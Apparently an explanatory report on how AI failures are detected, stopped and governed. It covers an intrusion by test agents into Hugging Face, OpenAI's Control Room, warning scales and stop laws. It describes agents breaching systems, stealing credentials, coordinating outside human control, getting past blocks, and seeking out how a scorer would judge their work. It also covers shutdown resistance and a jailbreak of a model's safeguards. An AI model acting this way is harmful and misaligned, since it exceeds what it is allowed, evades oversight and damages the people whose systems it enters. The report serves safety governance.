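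Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the intruding agents. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* puts the first at 02:28 UTC on July 9 and the last at 14:14 on July 13, after Hugging Face's security team had cut off network access. The agents took 1,135 actions on July 10, mostly to explore. The attack was fastest on Saturday, July 11, when they took 7,677 actions after finding a way in. They went from running commands on one part of Hugging Face's production systems to having administrator-level access across several clusters of servers in under 13 hours.

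Hugging Face contained the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible. Several of its security tools had produced signals, but nobody connected them or gave them high enough priority while the attack was running, according to noze. Hugging Face credits AI-assisted monitoring with linking the signals and exposing the break-in. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) adds that AI agents analysed the attack logs in hours, which would usually have taken people days.

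Hugging Face first tried commercial models for that analysis, but they refused to help because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It switched to an open-weight model running on its own computers. The company advises other defenders to choose and check such a model before an emergency, while they have time.

*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected with the tests. But Hugging Face had to rebuild roughly a third of its infrastructure, according to SANS's *SEC536*, a course on testing the security of AI systems.

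Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer, to ask whether its own data were safe. On July 19, OpenAI's staff stopped the tests after an alert about a different set of actions, against OpenAI's own systems. The next day they asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials they had found among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already cancelled them because of the attack, which was how OpenAI realised its own agents were the attackers (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

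Between July 16 and July 20, the world knew about an attack by unidentified AI agents. Schneier argues that if the model had come from a Chinese company, the result would have been an international crisis. In a tense period, four days might be long enough for a government to blame the wrong country and perhaps retaliate against it.

### How many agents took part

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between July 8 and 13, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

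More than 50 agents had joined the board within a few hours of its first message, and about 700 were attacking by the afternoon of July 11. If these figures are comparable, the number of agents involved doubled about every 17 hours. This was slower than in the hypothetical example, but fast enough for the number to grow more than sixfold over a two-day weekend.

OpenAI unknowingly helped this growth by launching further batches for its tests on July 10 and 11, which supplied the attack with new participants. Activity fell after many of the agents' runs ended early on July 12, but Wijk and colleagues do not know why they ended. OpenAI still had not recognised the attack, so it may have been lucky that the number of attackers fell when it did.

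The investigation covers only the week from July 7 to 13. The three researchers had to examine over a thousand very long transcripts and relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They published their findings on August 26, more than six weeks after the attack ended. A full explanation may always take weeks, so responders have to be able to stop a failure before they understand it.

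### The slowest step

The table shows how long some of the main stages took. The times in the last row are in UTC.

| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| A team at OpenAI sees the message board, May 26 | First security alert, June 27 | 32 days |
| First security alert, June 27 | OpenAI takes the affected service offline, July 5 | 8 days |
| Agents first extract internal data from Hugging Face, July 11 | Last action at Hugging Face, July 13 | 58 hours |
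| Last action at Hugging Face, July 13 | OpenAI recognises its own agents, July 20 | 7 days |
| New alert at OpenAI, July 19, 12:03 | OpenAI begins to stop the tests, July 19, 17:37 | 5 hours 34 minutes |

Confirming that the unusual behaviour was serious took far longer than any other step. An internal team saw it in May, but staff did not begin to stop the tests until 54 days later, mainly because nobody had judged the behaviour dangerous enough to end them for good. Once OpenAI decided in July that it was serious, staff began stopping the tests within hours.

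Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) puts much of the blame on monitoring that failed to alert the researchers running the tests. Better monitoring would have helped in July, but the signs in May and June reached people at the company. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several of them. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

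The agents had a lot of time even in the last and fastest stage. Between the alert on July 19 and the start of the shutdown, they read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. These included credentials for the tool OpenAI used to monitor its own security.

OpenAI has since set much shorter limits. Its monitors should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. In severe cases, if staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they should pause the activity. If these limits had applied on July 19, the tests would have stopped by about 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before the agents read the secrets.

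The most useful change is that someone now has to make the case for continuing a test, whereas in June someone had to make the case for stopping it. This leads to more false alarms, but it may still be worthwhile. Suppose that pausing a test costs $10,000 and prevents $10 million of damage when the alarm is real. Staff should then pause whenever the chance that the alarm is real exceeds one in 1,000. The balance would be different for an AI system that runs a hospital, where an unnecessary pause could kill people.

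OpenAI says that its current monitors, which read the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company built these monitors knowing what had gone wrong, and the next failure may look different.

In this case the slow response did not lead to irreversible harm. Hugging Face was able to cut off its own network, and the agents had a narrow aim, which according to Wijk and colleagues was mainly to find out how an automatic scorer would judge their work. Agents trying to cause as much damage as possible would have had nine days between first extracting data from Hugging Face and OpenAI discovering that it was responsible.

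### Warning levels

Staff can confirm a failure sooner if they have agreed beforehand what a serious one looks like. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, propose a scale for this purpose. They work at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, and adapted a method that intelligence agencies use to watch for approaching threats. An analyst looks for seven indicators:

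- **Scheming:** the system secretly pursues aims of its own while appearing to be aligned.
- **Manipulation:** it exploits vulnerable people, or coordinates with other AI systems to get around human control.
- **Deception:** it systematically gives people false beliefs.
- **Self-preserving behaviour:** it tries to avoid shutdown, correction or replacement.
- **Unauthorised resource acquisition:** it obtains access, data or human help that nobody has allowed it to have.
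- **Goal misgeneralisation:** it competently pursues the wrong goal in a new situation.
- **Drift:** it gradually becomes less aligned while in use.

The scale has five warning levels above a baseline of zero, at which nobody has observed any of these indicators.

| Level | Main signs |
|---|---|
| 1 (low) | Indicators appear only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 (medium) | There are isolated incidents in real use, or several studies find the same indicator |
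| 3 (high) | Repeated incidents show a consistent pattern, or two or more indicators appear together |
| 4 (severe) | Incidents are widespread, three or more indicators appear in one case, systems conceal their behaviour strategically, and measurable harm has occurred |
| 5 (emergency) | Control mechanisms have failed, corrections do not work, and harm is occurring on a large scale |

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take no position on the present level, and the July incident shows why it would be hard to agree on one. The agents were in a controlled test, which suggests level 1. But the case also involved deception, unauthorised resource acquisition, coordination outside human control and measurable harm to another company, which are signs of level 4. A system may be rated safe until it gets out if the scale gives much weight to where it is running. Responders could reduce this problem by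 setting the level by the most serious sign they see.

The upper levels may come too late to serve as warnings. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that by level 4 the systems may already be widely used, and that AI may act too fast for people to contain once they detect a problem. An organisation that adopts the scale should therefore link its first protective measures to level 2 or 3, when stopping a system is still easy.

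The scale also depends on whether people can see the indicators. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee. If that continues, a low warning level could mean either that systems are behaving well or that their overseers are missing more of what they do.

Progress in AI may also shorten the time available during an event. If later agents spread twice as fast as the rogue program in the hypothetical example, they would pass the limit of 1,000 computers after 30 hours instead of 60, and the quick response, which takes 54 hours, would come too late. A team that needs three years to build a safeguard should therefore design it for how fast it expects agents to spread by then.

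## What can be stopped and undone by technical means

A team that stops a failure in time still has to deal with what happened before the stop. Hugging Face still had to rebuild part of its infrastructure after shutting out the agents in July. The order also matters, because if a company restores a damaged database before stopping the agent that damaged it, the agent can damage it again.

### Which harms people can reverse

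The table lists some harms that an AI system might cause, roughly from the easiest to reverse to the hardest.

| Harm | What people can do | What they cannot get back |
|---|---|---|
| A model on its developer's own servers misbehaves | Withdraw the model | Anything it has already done |
| An agent deletes a database | Restore a backup | Changes made since the backup |
| An agent sends a payment | Ask the bank to recall it | Money the recipient has already moved |
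| Somebody breaks a common form of encryption | Replace it over several years | The secrecy of messages already copied |
| Somebody publishes private records or a model's weights | Ask websites to remove them | Copies that others have downloaded |

A backup can undo damage only if it was made before the damage began. A company that backs up its records every night can lose up to a day's work. But if an agent has been altering the records unnoticed for three months, the company needs a backup more than three months old, and staff then have to re-enter all the genuine changes since.

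Some secrets can be made worthless after they leak, even though the leak itself can't be reversed. A company can change a stolen password within minutes, but it can't do the same for stolen biometric data because, as Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* points out, people can't replace their faces or fingerprints.

Harms also become harder to reverse with time. A bank may be able to recall a payment in the first hour but not after the recipient has withdrawn the money.

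### Replacing broken encryption

Much of the encryption on the internet relies on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a reasonable time. A powerful enough quantum computer could solve some of them, so the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its first three "post-quantum" standards in August 2024. Two of these, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on problems about lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions.

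In late 2026 AI companies announced two unrelated sets of discoveries about encryption. They published one in full and are withholding the details of the other.

On November 30 Anthropic published four papers on lattices written by an internal Claude model. One describes a new quantum attack on problems of the kind used in ML-KEM and ML-DSA. A panel of 21 independent cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), examined it. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) reports that the attack against the current standards needs vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which are themselves far from practical.

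The attack matters because the number of steps it takes grows slowly as the problem gets larger. As a simplified example, suppose the old attack takes 2^*n* steps, where *n* is the size of the problem, and the new one takes 2^1000 × *n*^(log₂ *n*) steps. When *n* is 1,000, the old attack takes 2^1000 steps and the new one about 2^1099, so the new one is far slower. When *n* is 2,000, the old attack takes 2^2000 steps but the new one only about 2^1120. Cryptographers often respond to a better attack by making the problem larger, but that would help much less than they had thought against an attack like this one.

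CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack soon, but nobody knows whether this will make the actual standards easier to break. According to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), Anthropic has become somewhat less confident in structured lattices, the efficient kind that both standards use. The other three papers made the company more confident in unstructured lattices, which are less efficient.

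The withheld discoveries concern other encryption, which is in use now. In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had independently discovered flaws in some of the encryption that internet users rely on. Because the flaws lie in the mathematics itself, a software patch cannot remove them. The companies say that the post-quantum standards do not share these weaknesses and that the public faces no immediate threat. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that US security agencies also see no "immediate and widespread threat".

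Outsiders cannot check these assurances because the companies are not publishing their methods. Secrecy gives defenders time to replace the encryption before attackers learn how to break it, but nobody knows how much time. The companies acknowledge that laboratories outside the United States are also doing this research.

Replacing encryption takes years partly because many applications and devices come with their own, and organisations have to update each one separately, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. Some devices cannot easily be updated. The US National Security Agency warns that equipment bought now without post-quantum protection could be expensive to replace later, according to The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026).

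The most important US federal systems have until the end of 2030 to switch to post-quantum methods for establishing encryption keys, and until the end of 2031 to do the same for digital signatures. The remaining federal systems have until 2035. Britain also aims to finish by 2035, according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic’s findings leave digital identity’s post-quantum transition on track*.

The discoveries have already made these dates look late. NIST had published its transition report, Moody, Perlner and colleagues' *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (2026), only in October. On December 3, NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards but urged organisations to speed up the change "aggressively". It plans to publish a faster timetable but has not yet given new dates. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to take several years to convert their own systems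 and now intend to do so by the first half of 2027, but few hospitals or water companies have as many engineers to do this work.

Even a complete replacement would not protect messages that had already been copied. Suppose a hospital changes its encryption in 2031 and somebody becomes able to break the old kind in 2040. An eavesdropper who copied the hospital's messages in 2030 could then read them, including records that should have stayed private for another 20 years. Changing in 2027 would protect messages sent between 2027 and 2031, but not earlier ones. Digital signatures are easier to repair, because a forged identity card stops working once officials no longer accept the old kind of signature.

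The new encryption might also turn out to be weak, so CIRG recommends combining methods that rely on different mathematics and designing systems that let engineers replace any one method quickly. Like layers of defence, the methods protect best together if they are unlikely to fail for the same reason.

### How OpenAI stops a research job

Stopping an AI system is much easier when it runs on its developer's own computers. On November 9, 2026, OpenAI introduced a system for doing this across its research, described in OpenAI's *Control Room*. It works in four steps:

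1. When a researcher starts a job, such as a training experiment or a test, the job obtains an identifier from Control Room. If the job uses a model as an agent, it also needs an approved safety case, which is a reasoned argument that the job is safe to run.
2. Each time the job needs output from a model, it sends its identifier to the inference engine, the software that runs the model.
3. The engine checks whether Control Room still authorises the job.
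4. If a person or a monitoring system has ordered the job to stop, the engine refuses the request, and the model produces nothing more for that job.

The stop takes up to 35 seconds because the inference engines store authorisations briefly instead of checking each one afresh. OpenAI hopes to reduce the delay to zero. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains that the company put the mechanism in the engines because every job has to go through them, while researchers often change the code of individual jobs. The stop therefore does not depend on a faulty experiment shutting itself down correctly.

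If Control Room itself fails, the engines refuse all requests until it works again. In a laboratory, researchers lose some time, but the same rule could be dangerous in a hospital.

The 35 seconds begin only when a person or a monitoring system orders the stop, so they exclude any delay before that order. In September, an agent in training reached an outside chatbot from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*, a monitor raised the alarm within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later. But the automatic stop did not work as expected, and staff were confused about whether to end the run. They ended it by hand two and a half hours later.

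At the pace of the Hugging Face intrusion's busiest day, agents would take about three actions in 35 seconds and about 800 in two and a half hours. Control Room could prevent another failure of the automatic stop, but people could still disagree about whether to use it.

CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that stopping the model's output may not stop the program that was using the model. OpenAI has not published independent test results or said how often it has used the system and how many of those stops were false alarms. Control Room covers only research, and the company has separate means of taking down the models it offers to customers.

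Monitoring a model adds about 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run it, according to an estimate reported by TechSpot. A company under pressure from competitors might be tempted to monitor less to save some of that computing power.

Restarting can take much longer than stopping. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI paused its frontier models in research jobs that could run code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed the jobs one at a time. It says meeting its new security standards has caused great cost and delay. In September it again paused training its most powerful models, after one gained limited access to the internet. Training resumed on October 1 with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

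### What a system needs to keep running

Control Room would not help against a system running on somebody else's computers. For such cases, Gruetzemacher first lists what an advanced AI system would need to survive and operate: data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity. It would need all five to operate worldwide, though some of them might be enough to keep it going in one region. People could contain the system by taking away enough of these to stop it acting freely, even if they could not destroy it.

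The right way to stop a failure depends on whether it is an accident or the work of an adversary. An accident, such as trading systems reacting to one another too quickly, stops when people disconnect the systems. For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, which are automatic measures that engineers install beforehand and can reset quickly. Stock exchanges already halt trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut down when they exceed safe limits.

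Gruetzemacher recommends responding to an adversarial system, which adapts to what people do, with measures that become more severe in stages. Each stage would require approval from more senior officials than the one before. People would keep each measure in place until they had confirmed that it was safe to lift.

The framework has three severity classes, based on how much infrastructure people have to restrict.

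| Class | Extent of the restrictions | Examples for accidents | Examples for adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most one data centre | Automatic shutdown, limits on the speed of decisions | Closer monitoring, isolation of the system |
| 1 | Substantial limits on infrastructure | National emergency shutdown of AI systems | Cutting networks, denying computing power |
| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown | Coordinated shutdowns in several countries | Shutting down electricity and production |

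The July intrusion probably belongs in class 0, because OpenAI and Hugging Face could each deal with it on their own computers. Gruetzemacher expects a large jump between this class and the next. A system that has spread beyond one data centre has probably spread to many, so shutting down two or three would achieve little.

How far a system has spread can matter as much as its ability. A very capable system that has only just escaped may still depend on a few identifiable computers, so there is a short time in which a limited measure could work. Many much weaker agents, spread over cloud services and home computers, could be harder to remove. This is another reason to act on early signs, even uncertain ones, while the measures needed are still limited.

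Circuit breakers are the easier part of the framework to adopt, because engineers know how to build them and they face little political opposition. They are less useful against a gradual loss of control, because there may be no sudden change to trigger them. For example, a limit on how fast AI systems may trade would not help a bank that has slowly lost every employee who can trade without AI.

### Removing the threat before lifting restrictions

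Containment alone leaves the cause in place. If officials reconnect a network while the system that made them disconnect it is still there, they face the same threat again. Gruetzemacher therefore adds a separate stage, threat neutralisation, before officials lift the restrictions.

Technical recovery may be simple after an accident. If two systems had been driving each other to use more and more electricity, engineers could remove the link between them and restart both in a "safe mode" with limited functions until they had finished their checks. After an attack by an adversarial system, people would also have to look for hidden copies that could restart later. A lack of suspicious network activity would be poor evidence that none remained, because a hidden copy might do nothing until the restrictions ended.

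The surest method is to leave some restrictions in place indefinitely or replace the affected computers and networks. Gruetzemacher thinks people are unlikely to choose this unless the damage is already close to existential, and they would be strongly tempted to reconnect. Suppose that a shutdown costs a country $5 billion a day, and that each day of searching halves the chance that a hidden copy remains, starting from 50 per cent. After five days the chance is below 2 per cent, and another day lowers it by less than one percentage point. Whether that is worth another $5 billion depends on how much damage the copy could do. It would be worth it if the copy could cause a catastrophe costing trillions.

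In practice, officials would not know these figures, but they could decide in advance what evidence to require before reconnecting a hospital, a bank or a data centre. Agreeing on this early would be easier than doing so while people were losing money or going without medicine.

### Last-resort options

If a hostile system had already spread around the world, ordinary containment might not reach it. Gruetzemacher summarises three kinds of global response that Vermeer, a researcher at RAND, assessed in 2025: specialised AI tools to fight the system, a shutdown of the internet, and high-altitude nuclear explosions, whose electromagnetic pulses would disable electronics over large areas.

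The AI tools would do the least collateral damage if they worked, but they do not exist yet. One would hunt down the hostile system. Another would compete with it for computing power, though Vermeer was unsure whether it could compete successfully. Gruetzemacher adds that the hunting tool would probably have to be as unrestricted as the system it hunted, so people might stop one system only to lose control of another.

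Vermeer considered a complete shutdown of the global internet particularly difficult. Partial disruption is more feasible and might slow a hostile AI system, but probably wouldn't stop it from spreading. Even a regional disruption of several days could interrupt deliveries of food and medicine, because suppliers rely on digital networks to coordinate them.

Of the three methods, electromagnetic pulses would do by far the most harm. Gruetzemacher puts them in the same class as shutting down electricity, which could disrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people. They could also damage equipment needed for recovery. None of the three methods is a substitute for stopping a system before it spreads.

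### Objections to relying on a stop

Stopping a failure can do more harm than the failure itself. Gruetzemacher proposes using a class of measure only when the failure would do at least about as much harm as the measure. The harm from a measure grows with time, so a shutdown that is tolerable for a day may be deadly after a month.

The calculation also has to include the chances that the alarm is real and that a shutdown would work. Suppose that if the alarm is real, the system will kill 1 million people unless it is stopped, and that a shutdown would certainly stop it but would itself kill 100,000. The shutdown then saves lives on average only if the alarm is more than 10 per cent likely to be real. If the shutdown has only a 50 per cent chance of working, that threshold rises to 20 per cent. If backup supplies of food and power reduced the deaths from the shutdown to 10,000, the two thresholds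 would fall to 1 and 2 per cent. Preparing society for a shutdown therefore lets officials act on weaker evidence.

This matters especially for the most severe measures. Gruetzemacher would require extremely high confidence before anyone shut down critical infrastructure across a country, but concedes that people are unlikely to reach it quickly. Without preparation, officials might have to choose between a shutdown that could kill many people over a false alarm and waiting until it is too late.

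Another objection is that copies elsewhere keep running. Control Room can stop a model at OpenAI, but not a stolen copy, an open-weight model or a similar system at another company. All of these still need computers and electricity, and the largest need specialised equipment that is easier to locate than an ordinary laptop, but smaller models may run almost anywhere. Sienicki and Sienicki give distributed systems as one reason an off switch may not be enough, along with late detection and people's dependence on the systems they would have to switch off.

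AI systems may also resist being shut down, as some models have done in experiments. The danger depends on whether they can interfere with the means of stopping them. Control Room does not need the model's cooperation, because the engine rejects further requests. Gruetzemacher suggests robots that stop working unless people regularly renew their authorisation. Such robots would stop if people lost contact with them, whereas a conventional off switch works only if somebody can still reach it.

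## Who has the authority and the means to order a stop

Even an accessible off switch is of little use unless somebody knows it is needed and has the authority to use it. Governance capacity in an AI emergency is a society's ability to learn of a failure, decide what to do about it, and enforce the decision. If any of these abilities is missing or slow, people may run out of time even when a technical stop exists.

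*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) begins with an escalator, a much simpler machine than an AI system. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them, and he died ten days later. The transport authority then ran a campaign reminding people to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a woman in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes.

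Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, analyses stopping along four dimensions. The table compares the escalator with an AI agent on each.

| Dimension | Question | Escalator | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical affordances | What can people stop, and how? | One button halts the machine | Several partial stops, which the agent may get around |
| Interruption authority | Who may stop it? | Anyone present | Developer, customer and infrastructure firms, each for its own part |
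| Epistemic triggers | What evidence is enough? | A visible danger | Largely whatever the company itself considers enough |
| Epistemic standing | Whose knowledge counts? | Everyone's | Mostly the developer's, though customers and users see part of the problem |

### How people have stopped harmful AI systems

To find out what happens in practice, Perez studied the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classified 1,400 incidents under fixed rules, and Perez resolved their disagreements using a procedure set in advance. After Perez excluded cases in which AI was only incidental to the harm, 1,213 incidents remained.

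In 972 of these cases, or 80 per cent, nothing stopped the system. Of the 241 stops, companies made 76 themselves, governments ordered 58, courts ordered 41, and platforms or cloud providers made 34. Only 32 came from a cut-off built into the system, which is what most people think of as a "kill switch".

A stop was available but unused in 340 of the 972 cases. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but 126 lacked the technology and 506 lacked the authority to use it. How often each was missing depended heavily on the kind of harm.

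| Type of harm | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |

The authority to order a stop was missing in 87 per cent of the cases involving systems that do not act by themselves, but in only 14 per cent of those involving agents. A new law that only lets officials order a stop might therefore do a lot about fraud or biased risk scores but little about a runaway agent, unless it also requires companies to build the means of stopping one.

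The evidence about agents is limited, however. It comes from 35 cases. Technology was missing in 30 of them, of which 15 involved vehicles, eight robots and only six software agents. The data also end in May 2026, before the intrusions that companies disclosed that summer.

Some of the classifications are debatable. Deepfakes and similar content were classed as a legal problem, although Perez accepts that there is no reliable technical way to screen such content either. This raises the share of cases in which authority was missing. The two models agreed in about 80 per cent of cases on what had stopped a system, but in only about 60 per cent on whether a stop was feasible. Perez also rechecked 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed and changed five, so the two could make the same mistake.

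It is also hard to distinguish interrupting a harm from responding to one that is over. Perez counts Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests as a stop, though it came after a car had killed a pedestrian, but does not count a shopping mall's withdrawal of its security robots days after one had run into a child.

The database collects things that went wrong, so it seldom includes harms that somebody quietly prevented. The 80 per cent figure is therefore not the chance that people would fail to stop the next dangerous system. The finding that institutions stop systems more often than built-in switches do is more reliable, because the difference is so large.

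### Learning of a failure too late

Australia's experience in 2026 shows how long a government can be unaware of a failure in its own systems. Early on June 19, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent was researching medical spending for an internal test and lacked the usual safeguards. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying that the agent met blocks telling it "no" and found a way around them.

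Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the response to the breach from emails and text messages released in parliament. OpenAI's security team, reviewing billions of test and training runs, had recorded the breach by August 12, 54 days after it happened. OpenAI told Australia 29 days later, on September 10, by emailing an address that the agency responsible for Medicare keeps for tips from the public. Nobody there noticed the message for almost 36 hours. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator.

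The harm was small. The portal held aggregated statistics, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. But the government's systems had not detected the intrusion, so officials did not know about it until OpenAI told them. OpenAI said the delay after it found the breach was due to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. In a fast-moving emergency, even the government's nine days could have been too long.

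Reporting deadlines can shorten part of such a delay. California requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and from January 2027 New York will require it within 72 hours. The EU limit for serious incidents ranges from two to 15 days, depending on the type. If a 15-day deadline had applied from August 12, Australia would have heard by August 27, two weeks earlier than it did. With a 72-hour deadline, it would have heard 26 days earlier than it did. Neither deadline would have shortened the first 54 days, when OpenAI did not know what its agent had done.

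The state laws might not have helped Australia, because the breach might not have met their definitions and the reports would have gone to American officials. Both laws also require companies to notify an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. As Perez points out, neither law specifies what the authority should do next or gives it power to interrupt the model.

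Governments would learn of failures sooner if they depended less on developers. Banks and hospitals may see a failure before the developer does, but the EU's AI Act requires customers that use a high-risk system to report a serious incident to the developer first and then to the authorities. Perez wants customers to tell both at once, and wants outside evaluators to have a legal right to inspect models and challenge a company's findings. Anthropic and OpenAI have voluntarily agreed to admit independent evaluators.

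Outside checks become more necessary as AI does more of the research. Anthropic acknowledges in its safety policy that AI systems may one day do much of the analysis behind its risk assessments and may be good at obscuring evidence. It responds by demanding very high standards of evidence. Perez doubts that this is enough, because an AI that can tamper with the evidence might also make that evidence appear to meet the standard.

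### The order of June 12

In June the US government showed it could get a frontier model taken offline within hours. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, along with Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of cyber-defenders. Researchers at Amazon then got past some of Fable's safeguards and had it identify software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one.

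Accounts of the next few hours differ. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official said the administration had spent hours on June 12 trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company received a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to withdraw the model, with no details of the threat. The formal letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

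That is fast for a government, but the speed depended on Anthropic's cooperation. The company ran the models on servers it controlled, and it obeyed an order it disagreed with. If it had published the weights, the government could not have recalled them, and the model might have stayed online during a legal dispute if the company had refused to comply.

The letter's legal basis was open to challenge. It used export controls, which normally restrict what companies may send abroad. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China, yet applied to foreign nationals in general. It is also doubtful that querying a model on an American server counts as an export, since the model never leaves the server. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the legal theory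 plausible but points out that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, apparently because existing law did not clearly cover it.

The order was also imprecise. It barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone, including people who were using them to find and repair security flaws. CEPA, a transatlantic relations think tank, argues that an order meant to stop cyberattacks ended up hurting defenders.

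Accounts differ on whether there was an emergency. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the bypass made a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tested, including several weaker ones, could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it published the comparison, while the government disclosed no specific finding. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the blogger thezvi concludes that the government needs the power to take a model offline in an emergency, but that this was a false alarm.

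The reopening was more orderly. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and it blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. Government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extremely strong. On June 26 the government let some US organisations use Mythos again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls. Fable returned worldwide on July 1, though the new classifier also blocked more harmless requests. No law required this process of agreeing on a repair, testing it and restoring access in stages.

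### Powers on paper

Perez looked for a better legal basis in 40 instruments, including laws, technical standards and company policies. Only seven contain a binding requirement for stopping AI, and only three of those cover a running system: the EU's AI Act, an older South Korean law and Vietnam's new AI law. None of the 40 fully sets out how parties should coordinate a stop, what they must preserve, or when the system may restart.

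The table compares the main public powers with a bill in the US Congress.

| Law or bill | Who can order a stop | What they can order | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Restriction, withdrawal or recall of a general-purpose model | It covers the model's availability on the market, not a particular system in operation |
| South Korea's informatization law | Head of any central government agency | Emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or health | No dedicated body to organise the response |
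| Vietnam's AI law | Competent state agencies | Suspension or recall of a system | Usually requires a serious incident first |
| US AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | Secretary of Homeland Security | Slowing, suspending or shutting down a system | Requires an incident first, with no conditions for restarting |

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a company that disobeys its orders up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This gives a company that expects to stay in business a strong incentive to comply, but a fine does not itself shut down a system. The AI Act also requires high-risk systems to have a "stop" button or a similar control, but no public authority has the power to use it. A hospital that suspects its system is dangerous must suspend use of it and notify the supplier and the authorities, but other hospitals may continue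 using the same system.

The United States has no law designed for stopping a running AI system. An executive order in June gave AI security tasks to five senior officials without putting any of them in charge, and it explicitly did not require licensing of new models. According to Perez, none of the five was involved in the action against Anthropic ten days after the order. The voluntary accord that the president and leading AI companies signed in September contains nothing about halting a system.

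Two members of the House, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain several ways of stopping those systems, from suspending one pattern of use to shutting a system down. Developers would also have to preserve the model's weights and operating records so that investigators could work out what happened. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* reports that a Senate bill announced in September also proposes an "emergency button".

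The House bill would address some of the June order's faults by giving the government an explicit power and allowing narrower measures than a worldwide withdrawal. Its main flaw is that the secretary could act only after an incident. If the first incident were a catastrophe, the power would become available too late to prevent it.

Perez found that the frontier safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI provide for delaying a model's development or release, but not for halting a model already in use. OpenAI's Control Room, introduced after Perez's survey, provides for halts only in the company's research.

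### Enforcing a stop across several companies

An order can fail even when everybody accepts it, because different companies may control different parts of an agent. Perez identifies six places where people could intervene:

- the model's output
- the agent's connections to outside tools
- the server that runs the agent's program
- the servers that run the model
- the specialised chips beneath them
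- the electricity supply

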